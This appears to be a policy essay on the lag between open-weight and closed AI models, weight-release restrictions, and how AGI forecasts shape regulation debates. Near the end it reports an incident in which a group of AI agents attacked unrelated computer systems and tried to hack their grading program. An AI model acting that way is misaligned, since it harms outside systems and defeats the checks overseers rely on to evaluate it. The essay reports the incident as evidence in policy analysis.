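The lag between closed and open models sets the length of Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding when a public closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

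The 93-day lag includes the month since Kimi's weights came out, and it will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. On the day of their release, 4 November, the lag was 64 days, which better measures how long defenders had to prepare for a model like Kimi.

Other measurements give longer gaps, especially for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares an earlier open model with closed ones, both overall and in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates since early 2025.

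| Measured by | Date | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
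| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

Raschka's and Barry's figures show open models further behind in hacking, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, so the pattern does not always hold. The size of the gap may depend more on the choice of test than on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Open models may do better on public tests because their training included similar questions.

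The trend is also unclear. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from six to ten months for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's estimates for general ability don't show a steady change. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that those models may have reached the same scores earlier, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is probably longer than three months.

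A gap in months can be turned into a rough gap in ability. By METR's November estimate, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On that trend:

Ratio of time horizons = 2^(gap in months ÷ 3.6)

At METR's doubling time, the length of task a model can handle grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and about 3.2 in six. If the best closed model can handle a 27-hour task, an open model three months behind would manage about 15 hours, and one six months behind about eight and a half. These figures are only illustrations, because they combine different measures. Raschka's gap comes from a general index, Barry's from hacking tests, and the doubling time from METR's software and research tasks. A model can match another on one of these measures and be well behind on the others.

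### What a faster pace changes

The same formula shows why beliefs about the pace of AI affect the case for restriction. If time horizons doubled only every two years, a three-month gap would be a factor of about 1.09, so a company that published its best model would give the public something only slightly better than what was already available. The marginal risk would usually be small, and outside researchers would have years to study the model before a much stronger one replaced it. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away and progress will be gradual can therefore support openness without accepting much risk.

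At today's pace, publishing the best closed model would immediately give open models nearly double their current time horizon. If AI research speeds up until horizons double every 1.8 months, a three-month gap between open and closed models would mean a 3.2-fold difference in time horizon. Defenders would then face a much larger jump with no more time than before. Scrutiny would also become less useful, because researchers who need six months to find a model's faults may publish them when few people still use it.

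Whether a delay helps depends on what defenders can do with it. Suppose a company holds back its weights, but another developer will publish an equally capable model m months later. If defenders need D months to prepare, and start at once, then:

Months of danger avoided = the smaller of m and D

If m is three months, a browser company that needs one month to fix its flaws and deliver the update avoids the danger completely. Hospitals that need five years to replace their old systems avoid three months of danger but are still exposed for the other 57 months. Restricting weights works well when it gives defenders time for quick repairs, but it is a poor substitute for building defences.

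This calculation doesn't involve AGI. GLM-5.3 falls far short of most definitions of AGI, but it can still break into a browser. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could therefore reasonably want to restrict a model that can hack in 2026.

Expecting AGI soon adds one concern about open models that hacking doesn't raise. If a very capable model turned out to pursue goals its developers hadn't intended, a company could shut down a closed model, at least while it was still under control. With an open model, the company would have to persuade everyone with a copy to stop using it.

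### When near AGI favours openness

People who expect AGI soon also have reason to fear secrecy. The first company to automate its own research might gain abilities that no rival, court or government could match, which would make it much easier to seize power in the way MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. On this view, the closer AGI is, the more dangerous it is to let one company or government hold the only copy.

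This is a serious argument, but publishing weights may be a weak remedy. A citizens' group with a three-month-old open model would have only a fraction of the leading company's chips, so it could run far fewer copies. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and not many others could have done so even with the weights. Open weights would do more to check a company's power if several rivals had enough chips to use them. Outside inspection of the leading company's internal models, or legal limits on how it uses them, would address the danger more directly.

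The other argument is that restricting a model achieves little when someone else will soon publish an equally good one. The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren made this case in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), published in June, two months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. He agrees with the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries that powerful hacking abilities can no longer be reserved for people with good intentions. The release of GLM-5.3 two months after his article supports him. But defenders had already found thousands of flaws by then, so the delay was of some use even though it was short.

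The argument also depends on the assumption that open developers will keep up. The House chairmen say much of China's apparent progress rests on answers its companies harvested from American models through fake accounts. If they are right, American companies could widen the gap by keeping their best models for internal use, because rivals couldn't copy them. But the chairmen have a political interest in this explanation, and their claim doesn't show how much progress Chinese companies would have made without those answers.

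People with the same timeline can disagree about open models because they worry about different risks. Among those who expect AGI by 2029, someone who worries most about terrorists will probably want weights kept private, while someone who worries most about a dictatorship may want them published. Commercial interests add to the disagreement. According to the MAIAM paper, Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face favour open ones. Anthropic and OpenAI charge for access to their models, and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own.

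### What governments have decided

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured open models. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its weights, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. The plan cited innovation and influence as reasons. Open models could become global standards if businesses and universities around the world adopted them, and the government wanted those standards to be American.

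The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some of its documentation requirements, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, so developers of the largest open models have to follow the full rules.

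Those rules are harder to apply after a release. A developer can test its model beforehand but may never learn what people do with modified copies. De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that freely available models challenge traditional defences and existing approaches to regulation because they let many more people automate attacks. A fixed threshold for computing power also becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same abilities from less of it, and this happens sooner if AI advances faster.

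Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report for governments recommends no particular policy. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is especially hard for open weights, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. That is a reason for caution about the few models that might do great harm, though restrictions also do harm that lifting them doesn't undo, such as preventing research while they are in force.

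In the United States, attention has since moved from whether models are open to where they come from. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House chairmen's report of November 2026 found that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest, use Chinese open models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

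The chairmen's main worry is dependence, which is a concern regardless of when AGI arrives. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to replace. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can keep using weights it has already downloaded whatever Beijing decides. But it would need new versions to stay competitive, and the report notes that some developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

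A model's country of origin matters much less for misuse. A criminal can download Amazon's Ergo as easily as the Chinese model Kimi, so replacing Chinese open models with American ones would reduce dependence on China without making dangerous abilities harder to get.

The chairmen also say that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity, although Epoch AI had measured a gap of six to seven months a few weeks earlier. The disagreement may be small. The chairmen rely on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Epoch AI made its estimate in October, and six to seven months earlier is mid-March to mid-April, around the time of that announcement. The gap is less than five months if it is measured from the announcement to the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

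### Between open and closed

A staged release is a middle option between publishing a model immediately and keeping it closed forever. Developers give the model to a small group first and widen access as they learn more. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions over about nine months while it watched for misuse.

Recent stages have been much shorter. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before publishing it, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights followed after two weeks of safety evaluation. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Two weeks is enough time to find serious flaws and repair some of them, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that defenders need longer to change how they deliver repairs, because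 in October the model could still exploit the delay between a fix and an update.

OpenAI and Anthropic use a permanent version of the first stage, in which organisations must register before they can use the companies' most capable hacking models. This gives many defenders access without giving it to everyone, but the companies decide who counts as a defender, and a small foreign utility may not be approved. Giving researchers supervised access to the weights would preserve some of the scientific benefits of open models, but the researchers would still depend on the company.

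Another approach is to make the model safer to publish. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from the training data prevents misuse more reliably than teaching a finished model to refuse. This is promising for biology, where a developer can leave out much of the most dangerous material. It will probably work less well for hacking, because finding a flaw to exploit takes the same skills as finding one to fix. The update describes safeguards for open models as immature overall. The Singapore Consensus recommends testing what a model can do after being deliberately retrained for harm, since that is the version criminals will use.

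A developer could also tie release to defences instead of a fixed date. For example, it might promise to publish a model's weights once software companies had fixed most of the serious flaws the model found in common browsers and operating systems, and most users had installed the updates. These updates can reach most people within weeks, so the condition could be met within a three-month gap. Waiting for every hospital to install the updates would delay the release for years, and another developer would publish an equivalent model long before then.

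Delaying a release also has a downside for the developer. If it holds back a finished open model for six months, closed rivals' time horizons will grow to about three times as long in that time at the current pace, and few customers may want the model. A company that waits alone loses business to those that don't. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), in August some American companies were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese companies continued to improve their open models' hacking skills.

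Biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking, because nobody can send out an update that protects people from a new virus, and vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare than a browser fix. Someone can therefore consistently accept a two-week delay for a hacking model and oppose publishing any model that would guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

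## How timelines shape the argument about regulation

Governments can regulate the companies that train frontier models as well as the release of their weights. In late 2026 there are five main positions on such regulation. Each relies on a belief about timing, but few depend on a specific date for AGI, so opinions about regulation don't follow from forecasts as directly as people often assume. Someone can think AGI is near without wanting strict rules, or want them while thinking it is far away.

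| Position | Main measure | What it assumes about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or pause | Stop work on superintelligence, or stop the largest training runs | Dangerous AI could arrive before anyone knows how to control it |
| Coordinated slowdown | Companies and countries agree to limit the pace | Automated AI research may soon make progress too fast to manage |
| Testing before release | Independent testers examine frontier models, and the government can block them | Models are already dangerous or soon will be |
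| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | There is still time to learn before writing stronger rules |
| Minimal rules | Companies police themselves | Falling behind China is the more urgent danger |

### Bans and pauses

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. People can sign it without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2060 might support the ban because little is lost by prohibiting something nobody can build yet.

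The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose a much greater burden. It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, so its supporters need to think the danger is fairly close. The bill has not become law. Reason magazine objects that it would criminalise AI that already exists, and reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

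Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. According to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), he would exempt narrow models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Researchers could use the time to make those models more reliable and help repair critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, and his reason for changing his position is political and doesn't depend on a new forecast. He says companies blocked such rules for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

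### A coordinated slowdown

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The number of signatures later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

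The statement's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, so that a slowdown is possible if the world needs one. They do not call for an immediate slowdown. They say AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely could therefore still sign. The list of signatories is a poor guide to what the whole industry thinks, because 533 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July worked at Anthropic.

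In September some leaders went further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had made its models safe enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Six days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of other large AI companies added their support (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

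Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
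3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He does not want companies to stop training models.

### Testing before release

Amodei had already called for binding rules in a June essay. He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which regulators inspect before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The testers could be a public agency or private firms licensed by the government. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

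Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which already had hacking abilities, so a person who expects AGI in 2060 could accept the whole proposal.

Testing before release doesn't cover a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. This gap matters more to people with short timelines, because an intelligence explosion would begin with that kind of internal use. Amodei's September plan partly fills the gap, since the embedded evaluators would also look at how a company trains its models.

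### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass both laws and Illinois's SB 315.

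The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

The maximum fines differ widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the SB 53 maximum equals about 11 minutes of revenue, and the EU maximum is $1.5 billion.

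Amodei explains that Anthropic favoured disclosure in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. A law written too early might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could use to write better rules later. This plan works if those rules are in place before the danger arrives. By June 2026, Amodei thought it was time for the next stage.

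People who expect slow change can also support disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reporting among their "no regret" policies, because it is useful whatever happens.

### Minimal rules and the race with China

The Trump administration has mostly resisted binding rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a White House proposal, not yet enacted, that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator.

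On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page agreement asks companies to accept four layers of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by an independent board. The accord is voluntary, so the companies police themselves. Trump's adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force.

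The administration's main argument for speed is that China will not slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on China: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." His claim makes sense only if AI will be powerful enough to decide which country dominates. Bessent gave no date for AGI, but the argument is more urgent if AGI is near.

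### Will the state laws survive?

Congress could override, or pre-empt, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

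By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026) describes dozens of AI proposals, including these two. In early December there was still no federal standard. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the mix of state laws in place, but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

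Forecasts change how serious a three-year freeze looks. If the LEAP experts' dates are right, the freeze would very probably end long before AGI arrived, and the states would have time to act. If the AI Futures Project's November dates are right, AGI would probably arrive during a freeze that began in 2027, so the states might never get another chance to act.

Amodei now wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks people should still be able to sue a company that obeys the law if its carelessness causes harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with both positions.

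### Do short timelines lead to strict rules?

If they did, it would be hard to find people who think AGI is close and oppose strict rules, or people who think it is distant and support them. Both kinds are easy to find:

| | Favours strict rules | Opposes drastic restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is here or a few years away | Kokotajlo | Hodak |
| AGI, or its main effects, will take much longer | Marcus | Narayanan and Kapoor |

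Kokotajlo expects AGI within a few years and wants companies to pause. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, thinks today's models already count as AGI but opposes a ban on training more powerful ones. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that a pause would leave idle, also says AGI has arrived.

Gary Marcus doubts that current methods will soon lead to AGI. But in May 2023 he told the US Senate that AI systems should go through a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do. His concerns included false information and bad medical advice, which AI can produce without being AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change, but they would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict the technology.

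Surveys don't support a simple link between timelines and views on regulation either. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, those who consider AGI inevitable were keener on fast development. Most Americans are uneasy about AI's pace, even though the public expects less progress than experts do. Neither result is conclusive. A better test would be to ask the same people for a forecast and a preferred policy, then see how closely the two are related.

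People's timelines probably affect their views on regulation somewhat, since a person who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to campaign for a ban on superintelligence. But a short timeline makes both of the main fears more urgent. People who fear losing control of AI want to slow down, while those who fear losing to China want to speed up.

### The beliefs that matter more

The effect of a rule on catastrophic risk depends on several beliefs, and the date of AGI is only one of them:

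Risk removed = chance AGI arrives in time × chance it then causes a catastrophe × share of those catastrophes the rule prevents

Take Ana and Ben, who give AGI a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Ben thinks AGI would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a treaty limiting AI would prevent a tenth of such catastrophes because countries would cheat. Ana thinks the danger is 30% and that the treaty would prevent half:

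Ben: 50% × 2% × 10% = 0.1%

Ana: 10% × 30% × 50% = 1.5%

Ana has 15 times as much reason as Ben to support the treaty, although she thinks AGI by 2035 is only a fifth as likely as he does. If Ben also believes the treaty would add one percentage point to the risk that a dictatorship comes to dominate the world, he should oppose it.

The argument about regulation also depends on views about power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want AI companies to regulate themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticises Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties, but METR can't fine anyone.

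Someone who distrusts the government more than the companies may prefer a weak accord to a strong regulator, even if they expect AGI next year. Amodei tries to address this concern by allowing models to be blocked only because of the four dangers on his list and by asking for safeguards against political favouritism.

### Why Amodei changed his position

In January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but eight months later he wrote that companies must slow down. He argued in January that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast. Authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies held back, and he saw no way to make them stop.

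A new date for powerful AI doesn't explain this, because his January and June essays both point to about 2027 or 2028.

The September essay gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. But Amodei had predicted this in January, when he wrote that the feedback loop had already started and would accelerate rapidly in the coming months and years. Seeing his forecast confirmed may have made it feel more real, but the speedup can't have been a complete surprise.

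The second reason, which was new, was an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

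In January he had written that much stronger action might eventually be right, but only with better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". The incident seems to have given him that kind of evidence.

The third change the essay describes is that a slowdown could now achieve more. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from models that weak. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and hack computers, so researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to prevent this.

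Slowing down had also become more realistic. Researchers at rival companies had signed the July statement, and Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. This partly addresses Amodei's January worry about other American companies, but not his worry about China.

The two positions are also closer than the quotations suggest. In January, Amodei already favoured a "slight moderation" in the pace, which he said was possible for democracies if they kept advanced chips away from their rivals. In September he said progress would still seem fast. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

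Karpf suspects that self-interest limits what Amodei will do, noting that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals by then, and a leader has more to gain from a slowdown than a company trying to catch up. Nobody can rule out this motive, but Amodei had always had a commercial reason to want slower rivals, so that doesn't easily explain why he changed his position in September.

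### If China doesn't slow down

Bessent's objection is the most common one, and Amodei made it himself in January. How much it matters depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their normal pace, while China moves at a fraction c of the same pace. If c is larger than s, the delay that American companies can afford before China draws level is:

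Delay = L × (1 − s) ÷ (c − s)

If China continues at full speed, c is 1 and the delay equals the American lead, L, no matter how much the Americans slow down. The best open models, most of them Chinese, trail public American ones by three to seven months. A delay of that length would be shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

The result changes if China also slows. If American companies have a six-month lead and work at half speed while China works at three-quarters speed, the delay is 12 months. This is why Amodei combines a slowdown with tighter controls on chip exports. If Chinese companies rely on copying American models, as the House chairmen claim, an American slowdown would slow China too.

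An agreement with China could achieve more, but the American position is unclear. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed them. Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress recommends using the two governments' existing talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, so that they are ready if leaders want one.

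Others question the race itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and engineers. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the country that built it will still control it.

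The Toda Peace Institute criticizes Amodei's June plan for a coalition of democracies on different grounds. It argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as he says, rules that cover only one group of countries will not be enough. Anthropic argues in a paper about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules. Both can be right, since a country may want to be ahead when negotiations start. But trying harder to stay ahead gives its rival less reason to trust it.

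### Surveillance

Hodak replied to Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". This would be true of a ban on all AI training, because anyone can train a small model at home. But Hendrycks wants to pause only the largest runs, which need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could monitor a few companies and large data centres rather than everyone's computers.

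The objection becomes stronger the longer a pause lasts, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for the same ability. Suppose the requirement falls to a third each year. A dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would then need:

100,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1,200 chips after four years

Thousands of organisations might have that many chips, so inspectors would have to visit far more buildings. Governments might also want to restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre. An indefinite pause could therefore require something closer to the surveillance Hodak describes, while a slowdown of a year or two would require much less.

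### Rules that come too early or too late

Critics of early rules say such rules protect the companies that are already ahead. If testing costs a developer $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million. SB 53 reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governments could also pay for the tests.

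If strict rules mainly helped the largest companies, those companies would probably welcome them. Anthropic does, but Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, says OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. This suggests the audits would be a real burden even for a market leader.

Early rules can also be badly designed. Amodei admits this happened with Anthropic's own safety policy. He says that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort will very likely go into items that turn out to matter little, while the list omits some of the largest risks. A legislature may take years to correct such mistakes in a law, whereas a company can rewrite its policy in a few months.

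Waiting has its own cost, and this is where the pace of AI matters most. If a law takes two years to pass and METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then by the time the law takes effect they will have grown by:

2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100 times

Rules written for models that can handle a 27-hour task would then apply to models that can handle more than a year of work. If time horizons doubled only every two years, the same rules would apply to models with time horizons just twice as long, and legislators could wait for more evidence.

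One way to reduce both risks is to prepare the means of acting before deciding whether to use them, as the July signatories propose. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, takes a similar approach. They think there is good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress, so they favour measures that would be useful either way.

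Legislators could also put the goals in the law and let a regulator update the tests each year. The rules would keep up better with the models, but the regulator would have more freedom to make mistakes or favour particular companies. Two people who both expect AGI by 2029 may still disagree about whether to accept that risk or a slower law that could be two years late, depending on how much they trust the regulator.
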